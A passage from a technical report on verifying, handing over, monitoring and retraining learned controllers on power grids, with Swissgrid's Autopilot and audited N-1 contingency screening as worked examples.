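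Manoharan, of the Electric Power Research Institute in the United States, therefore uses the shortcut only to save work. For each decision, the software:

1. scores every listed contingency with the shortcut
2. picks a random sample, the *audit*, without looking at the scores, and runs full power flows on it
3. starts with the lowest-scoring group and enlarges it step by step, as long as the audited cases show with enough confidence that the group meets the budget
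4. runs full power flows on everything outside the group and skips the unaudited cases inside it.

The guarantee is

Pr[R(τ*) ≤ α] ≥ 1 − δ,

where τ* is the final threshold, R(τ*) the share of contingencies below it that would overload a line, α the budget and δ the accepted chance of being wrong. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, at least 90% of the possible random audits lead to a group in which no more than 5% of the contingencies cause an overload. This holds for any controller, because the audit comes from the operating point the controller has just proposed. A poor shortcut leads to more full power flows, not to a broken guarantee.

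Even if the audit finds no overloads, it must include at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) cases from the group, which is 15 cases for a 15% budget, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. If the smallest group has fewer cases than that, the procedure stops at once and checks everything.

| Test grid | Contingencies per decision | Overloads among skipped cases | Full power flows needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 173 | 1.2% | 71% |
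| 300 buses | 268 | 0.5% | 25% |
| 1,354 buses | 1,749 | 0.3% | 23% or 47% |

The paper gives both 47% and 23% for the largest grid, but only 47% fits its headline saving of 29% to 75%, since 23% would mean a saving of 77%. Manoharan also tested the guarantee over thousands of decisions with pooled contingencies. The guarantee allows the budget to be exceeded in up to 10% of decisions, and it was exceeded in 5.8% on the 118-bus grid and in none on the other two grids.

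In the most relevant test, replacing the usual dispatch on the 300-bus grid with an economic controller that ignored N-1 security raised the share of contingencies causing overloads from 30% to 61%. The old threshold let through 16.6%, just over the budget, while the audited method let through 4.3%. But the audited method needed 84% of the full power flows, so the saving fell to 16%. The controller was a conventional optimiser, and Manoharan leaves testing a trained controller to future work.

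The statistics are sound, but the guarantee is weaker than the N-1 rule, which allows no overloads. On the 300-bus grid, 0.5% of the roughly 200 skipped cases is about one missed overload per decision. With the budget at 1%, the method had to check every case on the two smaller grids and 76% of cases on the largest. Manoharan presents it as a screening tool and recommends always checking the highest-impact outages.

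### One switching action, step by step

Suppose a power line is at 96% of its limit at 5 p.m. and demand is rising. A learned controller proposes splitting a substation to reroute some of the power. The grid has 300 listed contingencies, and the owner has set α to 5% and δ to 10%.

1. The software confirms that the controller may switch this substation, that nobody has switched it in the past hour, and that the measurements are less than a minute old.
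2. A power flow with the substation split puts the most heavily loaded line at 84%.
3. The shortcut scores all 300 contingencies and predicts loadings below 90% after 240 of them.
4. Full power flows on a random 75 contingencies find no overload. Of these, 60 belong to the group of 240.
5. With no overloads in 60 cases, the upper limit for the group is 1 − 0.1^(1/60), or 3.8%. This is within the budget, so the software may skip the other 180.
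6. It runs full power flows on the 45 remaining high-scoring cases. In one of them, the loss of a transformer loads a neighbouring line to 103%.

The software rejects the action after 121 power flows instead of 301. The original line is still at 96%, so the fallback now has to shift generation, which costs money.

If step 6 had found nothing, the action would have passed with 180 contingencies unchecked. A 5% budget allows 12 overloads in the group of 240, and all 12 could be among the 180. Manoharan measured 12 milliseconds for each power flow on the 300-bus grid, so checking those 180 would take about two seconds. It makes sense for a controller that acts every five minutes to check them all. The audit is more useful when checking every case would take too long, as with pairs of outages. At the same speed, checking the 5.8 million pairs in the reduced New England model would take 19 hours.

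### What a check can miss

A check run on the simulator's grid model repeats that model's errors, including wrong inverter settings. It can also miss whole kinds of failure. Manoharan's method and Malik's shield check only line loadings. Han, Xu and Zhang (2025) note in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* that voltage instability triggered the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which affected around 60 million people for nearly ten hours. For the example voltage controller, checking only line loadings would miss the main risk.

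The choice of which failures to simulate matters as much as the simulation itself. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025), a learned controller simulates single-line failures before it switches a substation, but the designers removed one line from the list because losing it always led to a cascade. That is reasonable in a benchmark, since no action could pass otherwise, but on a real grid it would leave the most dangerous outage unchecked. Lists of single outages also omit cases where several solar farms shut down together.

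Calculation alone can't make up for a bad measurement, so another measurement is necessary. For example, if a frozen sensor gives the same reading for low and high voltage, a check cannot distinguish a case where switching in a capacitor would correct a low voltage from one where it would worsen a high one. Wan and colleagues proved that in such a situation, a check that approves the action at least 90% of the time when it is needed must also approve it at least 90% of the time when it is harmful.

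The check also has to finish before grid conditions change enough to make its result out of date. A full N-1 study takes too long for components that act within a fraction of a second, such as relay functions, so they have to rely on fixed limits and votes.

The hardest failures to catch are sequences of actions that are each acceptable on their own. For example, the dispatch controller that drains its battery too early every afternoon could pass the N-1 check at every step. Malik lists looking only one step ahead as a limitation. Owners can have the check simulate the next few hours using current forecasts and can set cumulative limits, such as a minimum battery charge at 5 p.m. Wan and colleagues require that the fallback still work after each action, which also helps if the owner tests this by simulating the fallback from the new state.

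### Does a strong check make the learned controller pointless?

If a program can judge any action, it could try actions until one passes, without a learned controller. The Jiangsu simulations support this approach, since random voltage settings, each tested with a power flow, solved slightly more cases than the learned controller did. The learned controller saved about 11 power flows per case, but that matters very little when there are five minutes to decide.

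A check evaluates a proposed action but does not find a good one. The controller in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* chooses from 2,030 switching actions and runs N-1 simulations only on the ten that its network ranks highest. With 268 contingencies at 12 milliseconds each, checking ten actions would take about half a minute, and checking all 2,030 would take 1.8 hours. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) similarly narrows the choice using a learned estimate of overload risk.

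Learning also improved the choice of action. A program that simulated all 2,030 actions one step ahead, without contingencies, and chose the best one scored 37.9 on the competition scale. The learned controller scored 43.8 without the N-1 step and 44.4 with it. In Malik's tests without outages, a controller that chose random actions behind a shield survived 102 of 200 steps, while a learned controller behind a shield survived 188.

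A neural network's speed matters less when its output must be checked. Giraud and colleagues' fastest networks were 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as a conventional solver, but those that still needed one power flow to complete their answer were only 40 to 140 times as fast. A full N-1 check would reduce the advantage further. The case for learning is therefore strongest for switching, where there are too many options to check them all, and weak for small problems such as the six generators and twelve capacitor banks in the voltage example. An owner can test whether learning helps by running the same check on proposals from the learned controller, proposals from a conventional optimiser and randomly generated proposals.

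## Handing over control in steps

An action check limits the harm a learned controller can do, but the owner still has to decide when the controller may act on the real grid, how much of the grid it may control, and what would end its permission. Swissgrid made these decisions for its Optimizer Autopilot, which forecasts the gap between Swiss supply and demand and activates balancing energy to close it. According to Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a set of slides for companies that trade on the Swiss market, a trial version started in November 2023 and the tool entered the control room as decision support in May 2024. Swissgrid began planning an automatic version in January 2025 and switched it on in May, after about a year of using the tool for advice. Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland 2026–2030* gives April as the month of the switch.

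### How the Autopilot chooses what to buy

The Autopilot works in two stages. A machine learning model first forecasts the imbalance for up to two hours ahead, according to Loser (2026), in *Active Balancing Meeting*. An optimisation program then decides how much energy to activate from each type of reserve. In 2025 there were three:

- *Secondary reserve* follows a signal that Swissgrid sends every second. It is fast and, on average, the most expensive.
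- *Tertiary reserve* runs in 15-minute blocks and needs at least 12.5 minutes from the order to full power.
- *Replacement reserve* came from a European platform and was the cheapest on average. The platform closed in December 2025.

Secondary reserve automatically covers any remaining imbalance, so the tool is meant to buy enough slower energy beforehand to keep this fast reserve free for emergencies.

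A simplified model shows why a better forecast saves money. Let t be the price of the slower energy, s the price of secondary energy, and d the cost of cancelling a surplus megawatt-hour with secondary reserve. The cheapest amount to buy, x, satisfies

F(x) = (s − t) / (s + d),

where F(x) is the probability that the need turns out to be below x. With made-up prices of 150 euros for t, 250 for s and 50 for d, F(x) is one third. Suppose the forecast is a shortage of 200 megawatts and the errors follow a normal distribution. With an average error of 81 megawatts, the tool should buy 156. With an average error of 51, it can buy 172 and leave less to the expensive reserve.

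In a third of such cases the tool buys too much, and Swissgrid has to activate reserve in the opposite direction. Some of these *counter-activations* are therefore part of the cheapest strategy, not a sign of a fault.

### What the savings figures can show

In November 2025, Swissgrid reported that the Autopilot carried out 96% of balancing activations and compared its results with those of the operators.

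| | Operators | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error | 81 MW | 51 MW |
| Replacement and tertiary energy | 240 GWh | 302 GWh |
| Secondary energy | 192 GWh | 139 GWh |
| Counter-activations | 51 GWh | 56 GWh |
| Projected annual cost | €256 million | €198 million |

The slides label the energy figures in gigawatts, but gigawatt-hours must be meant.

The 96% is a share of activations, which is a poor measure of the share of the risk. According to Swissgrid's 2025 results, the tool activates energy by itself only "up to a certain threshold", so the activations left to people probably include the largest ones.

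The forecast improvement is the most convincing result. From January 2024 to June 2025, the Swiss imbalance averaged about 127 megawatts in absolute value, so always predicting zero would have given an average error of that size. The operators' error was well below this, and the Autopilot's was lower still. Calmer conditions probably don't explain the difference, because the standard deviation of the imbalance fell by only about 5% from 2024 to 2025, according to figures from the Swiss regulator ElCom in Egli's *Meeting BGM Expertengruppe 2026* (2026).

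The cost figure is weaker because a few extreme periods account for much of the cost. ElCom found that half the cost of upward secondary energy in 2024 came from 1.8% of the quarter-hours, or about 160 hours. If the operators' period contained a few more of those hours than the Autopilot's, the Autopilot would look better even if it performed no better. Market participants' solar forecasts also became more accurate over the same period, and ElCom saw a clear drop in very expensive quarter-hours from May 2025, the month in which the Autopilot took over. Secondary energy activations fell by 22% in the first ten months of 2025, but Swissgrid credited the tool with only part of the fall.

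The projection implies a saving of 58 million euros a year, or about 39 million for the eight months from May to December. Swissgrid later put the actual saving for 2025 at around 20 million. The two figures may rest on different methods, but a buyer planning a similar tool should use the smaller one.

Swissgrid could have measured the benefit directly by using the Autopilot and the operators on alternate days. If the projection were right, each day without the tool would cost about 160,000 euros, so eight weeks of alternation would cost about 4.5 million. Eight weeks might include too few extreme hours to determine how much the tool saves, but they would still allow a fair comparison of forecast errors and secondary energy use.

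### When the market began to react

The Autopilot was trained on data from a market whose rules were about to change. In March 2025, before the tool took over, Swissgrid's *New pricing mechanism for balancing energy from 2026* (2025) announced that from 1 January 2026 companies would have a financial incentive to help balance the national grid. Each company that supplies or trades power has a *balance group*, an energy account in which purchases and sales should match. Under the old rules, Swissgrid penalised any mismatch, even one that reduced the national imbalance. Under the new rules, everyone pays or receives the same price, so a company with a surplus earns money when the country is short of power.

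The incentive is strong. Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting* (2024) estimated that when Switzerland is 500 megawatts short, a company with a surplus would have received an average of about 40 euros per megawatt-hour under the old rules and would receive about 270 under the new ones. Swissgrid also lets traders keep open positions of up to 50 megawatts each, depending on their collateral, and publishes the national imbalance within about 15 minutes.

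The traders and the Autopilot can therefore respond to the same shortage. Suppose the Autopilot forecasts a need of 200 megawatts and buys 172. If traders then add 120 megawatts, the remaining need is only 80 and the country has a surplus of 92. Because the tertiary order is already running, Swissgrid has to cancel the surplus with secondary reserve, the expensive product that the tool is meant to save.

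Swissgrid anticipated this problem. Its model was trained on two years of data from before the reform, which did not contain the new behaviour, so a backtest on the same data would have missed the problem too. In November 2025, Swissgrid planned to train a second model on recent data. It expected this model to do better when companies react and worse otherwise, so a third model would combine the two. Swissgrid also planned alarms, dashboards, a weekly newsletter and joint training for the control room.

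Large imbalances then became much rarer. From January to April, the national imbalance exceeded 500 megawatts in 230 quarter-hours in 2024, 179 in 2025 and 10 in 2026. But the remaining imbalance is harder to predict. Loser reports that it now changes direction 23.5 times a day instead of 19.7. Its correlation with its own recent values has dropped from 0.85 to 0.72.

After these changes, the average error alone can be misleading, because a tool could get worse at its job and still show smaller errors. If each value depended only on the one before it, even the best forecast would leave a share of 1 − r² of the variance unexplained, where r is the correlation between successive values. That share has risen from 28% to 48%. But the standard deviation of the imbalance fell from 176 megawatts in 2025 to 106 in the first months of 2026, so by this rough estimate the standard deviation of the best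 forecast's error would fall from 93 megawatts to 74.

Swissgrid made three changes to the Autopilot. Software now automatically selects the most accurate model, some models specialise in the newest patterns, and the optimiser accounts for uncertainty so that it triggers fewer large corrections. In the simplified formula, a less certain forecast also leads to a smaller purchase. The automatic selection needs care because the active model can now change without a person deciding to change it. Every candidate has to pass the same tests before the software can select it.

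The traders also brought new risks. About a quarter of their volume makes the imbalance worse, and Loser describes a case in which a destabilising position made a bad situation worse and Swissgrid had to use all its secondary reserve. Sudden changes of more than 150 megawatts in their combined position occur every week. The Autopilot receives data on these positions one minute after each quarter-hour, but companies often reported internal trades late or not at all. Since 23 June 2026, the power exchange's records have overridden the companies' own reports 15 minutes before delivery, according to Egli. Swissgrid also planned to start scoring traders in July on whether their positions help, and proposed excluding persistent offenders for three to twelve months.

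Nobody can yet say how much of the improvement comes from the Autopilot. Swissgrid reported that balancing energy costs in early 2026 were up to 75% lower than a year before. ElCom pointed out that the costs in January 2026 were very similar to those in December 2025, before the reform, and that the figures leave out what Swissgrid pays companies for helping. The June 2026 slides on the Autopilot include no new forecast error or count of counter-activations, so outsiders cannot judge how well the tool has adapted.

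### Why operators barely used the advice

During the year in which the tool only gave advice, the control room hardly used it. Operators were sceptical, and Swissgrid recounts that one asked, "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" The advice also took time that they did not have. The tool needed up to three minutes to calculate and left operators ten minutes to evaluate the result, which together fill most of a 15-minute cycle. Swissgrid's data systems had not been built for real-time work, and the company described the launch as "shaky" in its 2024 slides.

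Swissgrid first raised the tool's usage rate by bringing interns into the control centre to work with it. The teams then agreed in a joint meeting to try automation, and the tool's recommendations went directly into the operating process. That removed the extra work of using the tool, which was probably a larger obstacle than distrust. If operators aren't using an advisory tool, its owner should measure how long each recommendation takes to check before concluding that they don't trust it.

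This route left a gap in the evidence. An advisory stage should show how often operators catch the tool's mistakes, but it cannot do so if they rarely look at the advice, and interns' use of the tool is weak evidence of how operators would perform. Swissgrid could accept the gap because secondary reserve corrects most errors automatically and a wrong purchase usually raises costs rather than endangering security. The example voltage controller has no such backup, so its owner needs this evidence.

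### Oversight by habit

NERC has warned that human oversight becomes nominal when operators approve proposals out of habit. The failure budget for the voltage controller shows how easily this could happen. In advisory mode, the controller is allowed one dangerous recommendation in 1,050. The action check stops 99 out of 100 of these, so about one a year reaches the control room. An operator who is on duty a fifth of the time would see one every five years, among roughly 100,000 harmless recommendations. The budget assumes that this operator will catch it nine times out of ten, which looks optimistic.

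Full automation can also reduce operators' *situational awareness*, their grasp of the grid's present state and where it is heading, because people build it partly by making decisions. CIGRÉ notes that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid. At Swissgrid, operators now make about four of every 100 activations themselves. If the Autopilot fails, they have to take over an imbalance that changes direction about once an hour, and they need to know which orders are already running.

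There is very little controlled evidence on how operators work with AI:

- Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations for Power*, set out a way to measure trust and workload when a neural network assists with contingency analysis. They tried it on one pilot participant.
- Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed operators at TenneT and asked experts to comment on a new interface design. This work can suggest what operators need but not how often they miss errors.
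- Bannmüller, Cunat and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Model Inaccuracies in Transmission Network Reconfiguration via Diverse Alternatives*, tested a "human-in-the-loop" method for switching advice. Six formulas stood in for the operators' feedback, and no operators took part.

Neither these studies nor TenneT's test of GridOptions estimates how many errors operators let through, so an owner has to measure that number.

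The simulator test described earlier can do this if the owner runs the same recorded shifts with and without the tool. If eight operators each receive ten planted errors and together miss eight of the 80, the estimated miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 19%. At 19%, the voltage controller's allowed error rate would fall from 1 in 1,050 to about 1 in 2,000. Even that range is too narrow, because one careless operator could account for most of the misses. The planted errors should also be rare, since operators who see a bad recommendation every ten minutes stay alert. To test awareness, the trainer can pause the simulator, blank the screens and ask the operators which lines are close to their limits and what the controller did last.

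### Choosing scope, caps and hours

An owner can derive how much authority to hand over from the time that people need to step in. Suppose the grid can lose m points of voltage before it is no longer N-1 secure, and one wrong action costs s points. If the controller acts every five minutes and keeps making the same mistake, people have

⌊m / s⌋ × 5 minutes

from the first wrong action until the grid loses N-1 security, where the brackets mean rounding down. On the winter evening in the voltage example, m is 2 points. On a quieter day it might be 4.

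| What the controller may change in one cycle | Cost of a wrong action | Time to react, m = 2 | Time to react, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One capacitor bank and generator targets | 3 points | none | 5 minutes |
| One capacitor bank | 2 points | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Generator targets only | 1 point | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |

If operators need ten minutes to notice and correct a mistake, the controller should at first adjust only generator targets. It can also switch capacitor banks when the margin is at least 4 points, but it should change both at once only when the margin is at least 6. The margin is also a better guide than a timetable to when the controller should run, because software can calculate it every five minutes. A cap on the total change since an operator last confirmed the settings would protect the grid when nobody notices the first mistake.

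An owner may want to limit a controller to working hours in the first weeks so that the developers can be on site. But a controller that acts only from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays makes 480 decisions a week. Collecting the 16,000 clean decisions that support a limit of 1 in 5,300 would take 33 weeks, and none would come from a night or a weekend. Swissgrid's worst imbalances, for example, tended to fall on Sundays and public holidays. The controller should keep giving advice outside working hours so that engineers can review its choices in all conditions.

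### Moving forward, moving back and switching off

The owner should write the criteria for each step before the previous one begins. For the voltage controller, going from advice to acting alone would require:

- about 55 days of continuous decisions without a dangerous one, including some of the most stressed hours of the year
- a measured rate at which operators catch planted errors
- at least one successful handover to the fallback during a live shift.

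The rule for moving back should react faster than the rule for moving forward. At its limit of 1 in 5,300, the controller makes 0.38 dangerous proposals a week on average. If the owner withdraws authority whenever the action check finds two or more in a week, a controller exactly at its limit will lose authority by chance about three times a year. A controller that makes dangerous proposals five times as often will have a 57% chance of losing authority each week, so the owner would usually find out within two weeks. Requiring three in a week would cut the false alarms to about one in three years, but catching the worse controller would take more than three weeks on average. False alarms do little harm if operators can run the grid well by hand, and much more if they are out of practice.

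An off switch has the same weakness. It stops new commands, but a tertiary order that the Autopilot has already placed keeps running, and generators keep the last voltage targets a controller gave them. The procedure therefore has to specify which settings the fallback resets, and any operator on shift should be able to start the fallback without asking for permission. Regular practice helps operators stay able to balance the grid by hand. If Swissgrid's operators did this for one eight-hour shift a month, they would lose about 640,000 euros in savings a year, roughly 1% of the projected annual saving.

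Some changes, such as a new market rule, should move a controller back a step before any errors appear. Swissgrid announced the price reform nine months ahead. It could have lowered the Autopilot's threshold on 1 January 2026 and raised it again as data from the new market came in, giving up some savings in the first weeks. The plan it presented in November relied on new models, alarms and training instead.

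## Monitoring, retraining and incident review after deployment

The tests used to approve a learned component reflect the grid as it was at the time, and the grid keeps changing. Walter and colleagues at PJM use the term *model degradation* for the decline in a model's performance as live data move away from its training data. They found it hard to tell when to retrain the model or switch to the fallback, because the decline may be too gradual for any one day to stand out.

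### What to watch

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs outside the range of the training data | New conditions, before any error appears | Familiar inputs that now lead to a different outcome |
| Forecast error compared with the baseline's error | A forecaster that has got worse, whatever the reason | Weaknesses in conditions that have not occurred lately |
| Actions that the check rejects or corrects | A controller drifting towards the limits, or a mistake in the check's grid model | Errors that the controller and the check share |
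| Operator overrides | Problems outside the check's rules, such as a repair crew near a line | Errors that operators have stopped looking for |
| Time in fallback | Failing data feeds, or an envelope that no longer fits the grid | Bad decisions inside the envelope |

The top two rows correspond to a distinction in *An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of small local grids. *Data drift* is a change in the inputs, which engineers can measure by comparing the new distribution with the old one. *Concept drift* is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. For example, if thousands of homes install heat pumps, a cold day brings more demand than before, but the temperatures look the same, so engineers can see the change only in the forecast error.

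Checking each input separately can miss unusual combinations. Suppose the training data for a forecasting model cover demand from 3,000 to 6,500 megawatts and solar output from zero to 2,000. An hour on a sunny spring Sunday with 3,100 megawatts of demand and 1,900 of solar output is within both ranges, but the training data may not contain any similar hours. The owner can count the training hours within, say, 100 megawatts of the live values on both inputs and raise an alarm when there are fewer than 20.

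Time in fallback is the easiest signal to compare with the requirements document. The example voltage controller has to cover 95% of the year, which leaves 438 hours for the fallback. If the fallback has already run for 300 hours by the end of April, it will run for about 900 hours over the year at that rate.

An alarm also needs someone to respond to it. After a company defaulted in PJM's market for hedging congestion costs, PJM staff built dashboards to spot unusual bids. Volunteers watched them when they had time, changes in the market data broke the charts, and nobody had decided what to do about an unusual bid. Another PJM project could show unusual demand appearing as a storm crossed an area, but operators could not act on this information, and PJM ended the project. An owner should therefore record who must respond to each alarm, how, and by when. For the voltage controller, conditions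 outside the envelope start the fallback at once, while a rise in overrides could wait for an engineer on the next working day.

### An alarm on daily forecast error

Suppose a demand forecaster's daily error averages 500 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 120, and a change on the grid then raises the average to 620. The owner can raise an alarm when a single day's error is too high, or when the average error for a week is too high. Averaging over a week reduces the standard deviation to 120/√7, or about 45 megawatts. The table assumes that daily errors are independent and normally distributed, and that the change happens at the start of a week.

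| Alarm when | False alarms | Average wait until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One day's error exceeds 740 MW | 8.3 a year | 6 days |
| One day's error exceeds 860 MW | 1 in 2 years | 44 days |
| A week's average exceeds 590 MW | 1.2 a year | 9 days |
| A week's average exceeds 620 MW | 1 in 5 years | 14 days |

With each type of rule, faster detection means more false alarms, but weekly averages give a much better balance for a modest change like this one. They are too slow for a sudden, large change. If the error jumps to 1,500 megawatts on a Monday, a weekly rule does not raise an alarm until Sunday night. An owner can combine the 620 rule with the 860 rule and still expect less than one false alarm a year.

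These numbers are optimistic because the formula assumes independent errors. If the correlation between one day's error and the next day's is 0.5, the weekly 620 rule gives 2.3 false alarms a year instead of 0.2. Running candidate rules over a few years of recorded errors and counting the alarms is safer than relying on the formula.

Bad weather also raises errors even when the model is working properly. A 900-megawatt error is much less concerning when the baseline forecast is off by 1,000 megawatts than when it is off by 550. Applying the same rules to the difference between the two errors removes most false alarms caused by weather. This requires the owner to keep running the baseline forecast after the new one replaces it.

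### Sudden change and slow drift

The lockdowns of 2020 changed demand within days. Walter and colleagues report that weekday peak demand in PJM's area was 10.4% lower on average from March to May. In France, the shape of demand on a working day began to resemble a Saturday's, according to *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020). French forecast errors were around 5% in the first weeks, and experts had to correct the forecasts. One researcher forecast demand considerably better than the French system operator by treating the lockdown as a run of non-working days.

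Retraining would have been a poor first response to the 2020 lockdowns because the drop in demand did not last. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) estimates that lockdowns reduced demand by 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany. Demand then recovered quickly, in France almost to its earlier level, so a model retrained in April on lockdown data would have forecast too little demand by summer. The estimate comes from a model that was given the lockdown dates in hindsight, information operators did not have in March 2020. When demand shifts suddenly, an owner usually does better to correct the forecast by hand, or to forecast from days that resemble the new pattern, until it is clear whether the change will last. The new Swiss balancing prices of January 2026 were also a sudden change, but the change was permanent and the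 system operator had announced it in advance.

Data centres are a clear current example of slow drift. PJM's long-term forecast of January 2025 put growth in peak demand between 2024 and 2030 at about 32,000 megawatts, roughly 30,000 of it from data centres. That is about 5,000 megawatts a year, or 14 a day, which is too small to notice in daily errors. After a year, a model with no information on recent demand would forecast about 5,000 megawatts too low, around 3% of PJM's summer peak. Adding a constant to the forecast would not fully correct it, because data centres run day and night and respond less to the weather than homes do.

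An alarm for slow drift needs a fixed reference. Suppose the 500-megawatt error in the example grows by 10 megawatts a week. An alarm that compares each week's error with the average of the previous four weeks will measure a rise of only 25 megawatts however long the drift continues, so it will almost never sound except by chance. The weekly 620 rule compares each week's error with the original 500 megawatts and will probably sound by the ninth week. By then the error will have grown by 18%, so it also makes sense to review the trend on fixed dates without waiting for an alarm.

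### Data that the controller has shaped

After a learned controller has run for a year, most new grid data result from its own decisions. Retraining it on these data without correcting for that can teach it something false.

Suppose a capacitor bank raises the local voltage by 2 percentage points. On evenings with heavy demand, the voltage would be 94% of nominal without the bank, so the controller switches it on and the voltage rises to 96%. On quiet evenings the voltage is 98% and the bank stays off. In the log, the voltage is therefore 96% whenever the bank is on and 98% whenever it is off. A model trained on this log could learn that switching the bank on lowers the voltage by 2 points, and would then switch it off on the evenings that need it. Adding demand as an input does not solve the problem, because the log contains no example of heavy demand with the bank off.

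The action check distorts the data further. Rejected actions never reach the grid, so nobody observes their effects. If the check corrects a command but the log records only the original request, the model will learn to attribute the corrected command's effect to the original.

The remedies are fairly cheap:

- Learn the effects of actions from the simulator, and use live data to correct the simulator, since the physics of a capacitor bank doesn't depend on who switched it.
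- When two actions both pass the full N-1 check and score almost the same, let software choose between them at random and record the odds. Over a year this gives examples of both choices under similar conditions.
- Keep the records from before the controller entered service, when operators made different choices.
- Label each record with whoever made the decision: the controller, an operator or the fallback.

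Random choices must never include an action that the owner would otherwise reject, so the log will still have no examples of heavy demand with too little voltage support. The owner can study those conditions only in the simulator.

### When to retrain, and how to release the result

Owners can retrain a controller on a schedule or when an alarm shows drift. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) compared the two approaches for a company's capacity forecasts. Retraining only on detected drift took less time and usually lost little accuracy. It sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes did worse than monthly retraining. The study did not cover grids, but the time saved could be greater there because each new version has to pass safety tests. *Enhancing Forecasting Accuracy in Dynamic Environments via PELT-Driven Drift Detection* (2025) uses a method that searches past data for the dates on which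 their statistics changed, and retrains the model for the affected periods. Its tests included data on electricity consumption in buildings. The dates can help an owner decide how far back the new training data should go, though the method needs some data from after a change to identify it.

*Distributed Edge-to-Cloud Architecture for Continual Harmonic Load Modeling* (2026) describes a monitoring and retraining loop for a small model of how household equipment distorts the current. After each update, software scores the model on a separate four-second window of measurements. If accuracy is below 80%, the software collects new data, re-estimates the model and scores it on another window. It sends the new version to the central server only if accuracy reaches 80%. A higher threshold would trigger retraining on brief, unimportant changes, and a lower one would delay the response to important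 ones.

Testing a retrained model on new data before release is sound, but the pass mark for release should be higher than the threshold that triggers retraining. If they are the same, a model that scores 79% can be replaced by one that scores 80.5% and falls below the threshold the next day. The new version should also beat the old one.

Although a retrained controller counts as a new component, the owner doesn't have to repeat every test in full.

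| Earlier test | After routine retraining |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Check that the new training data still cover the envelope |
| Backtest | Repeat on the newest months and on a fixed list of extreme days |
| Simulation | Repeat in full, including frozen and missing measurements |
| Hardware test | Repeat a short timing run, or the whole test if the network's size, inputs or host software changed |
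| Shadow mode | Repeat beside the old version |
| Action check | Leave the limits alone, but recalibrate any threshold based on past operating points |
| Staged handover | Start again with a tighter cap on authority |

Shortening the simulation is dangerous when the controller is retrained monthly, because each new version is another chance for a bad one to pass. A controller with twice the tolerated rate of dangerous decisions has a 0.24% chance of making none in 16,000 independent scenarios, but a 13.5% chance of making none in 5,300. If all twelve versions in a year were that bad, at least one would pass the short test 82% of the time and the full test about 3% of the time.

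### Running the old and new versions side by side

For a forecaster the comparison is simple because both versions can predict the same day. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) retrained its models every month, using the latest month to tune them and all earlier data to train them. It compared models with the *Diebold–Mariano test*, which takes the difference d between two models' errors at each forecast and calculates

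average of d / standard error of that average.

The test divides the average daily difference in error between two models by its standard error, and a value above about 1.64 means that one model is better at the usual 5% level. Suppose a new version's daily error is 15 megawatts lower on average, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 60 megawatts. After 30 days the result is 15 / (60/√30), or 1.4, which could easily be luck. After 60 days it is 1.9. If the differences come in runs, the standard error is larger and the owner needs more days. The test compares only averages, so the new version should also match the old one on the extreme days.

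Controllers need more care, because running a new version beside the old one has the same limits as any test in shadow mode. Engineers must again rely on calculated effects and on simulations from the live state. The new version can then take over with a tight cap while the old one keeps running in shadow mode, ready to return. The voltage controller's trial requires about 55 days without a dangerous decision, so on this evidence an owner could release at most six versions a year. A controller that needs retraining more often must rely more on its action check and on limits to its authority.

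### What it takes to reconstruct a decision

A good log lets an engineer put a past decision through the same model again and get the same answer. The shadow-mode log already holds the inputs, the model version, the recommendation and what the operators did. Reconstructing a decision also requires:

- the timestamp and quality flag of every measurement
- a digital fingerprint of the file that holds the network's weights, and the versions of the surrounding software and grid model
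- the result of the action check, with the contingencies that it ran and any correction
- the command sent, the equipment's confirmation, and the operator's reason for any override
- the voltages five minutes later.

The fingerprint matters because staff can sometimes replace the weights without changing the program, as with the solar-plant controller in NREL's tests. The owner also has to keep every old version runnable. Logging a thousand eight-byte values per cycle takes only about 0.8 gigabytes a year. Each month, an engineer can rerun 20 old decisions chosen at random. If a result differs from the original, something is missing from the log.

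A rerun shows what the controller did but not why, because engineers can't read the reason from a neural network's weights. They can partly explain a decision by changing one input at a time. If replacing a suspicious sensor reading with the value from a neighbouring substation changes the decision, the sensor probably caused the original decision.

Utilities may be a long way from this standard. In October 2026, Wilden reported one unnamed expert's judgement that most of them could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. This was not a survey result, so it doesn't establish how many utilities have the problem. An article in Utility Dive, a trade publication, makes a similar claim about software that sorts security alerts. In its example, a monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day and an AI tool passes 500 of them to staff. Auditors could ask why the tool dismissed the other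 9,500, and the article concludes that most utilities could not answer. The equivalent on the grid is a controller that did nothing while the voltage fell, so the log has to include the cycles in which the controller took no action.

### New York's inquiry

On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The process begins as an inquiry based on the companies' own written answers, although Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*. The companies must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. They must report twice a year and state whether each model is classical machine learning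 or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

The order's definition of an AI system covers machine-based predictions, recommendations and decisions, so it includes forecasting tools, advisory tools and controllers. The commission's concerns include made-up outputs, cyberattacks, configuration errors and "functional brittleness". Known uses range from outage prediction to customer service, and Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, also mentioned system inspections. The order probably does not apply to NYISO, the state's system operator, which federal regulators oversee.

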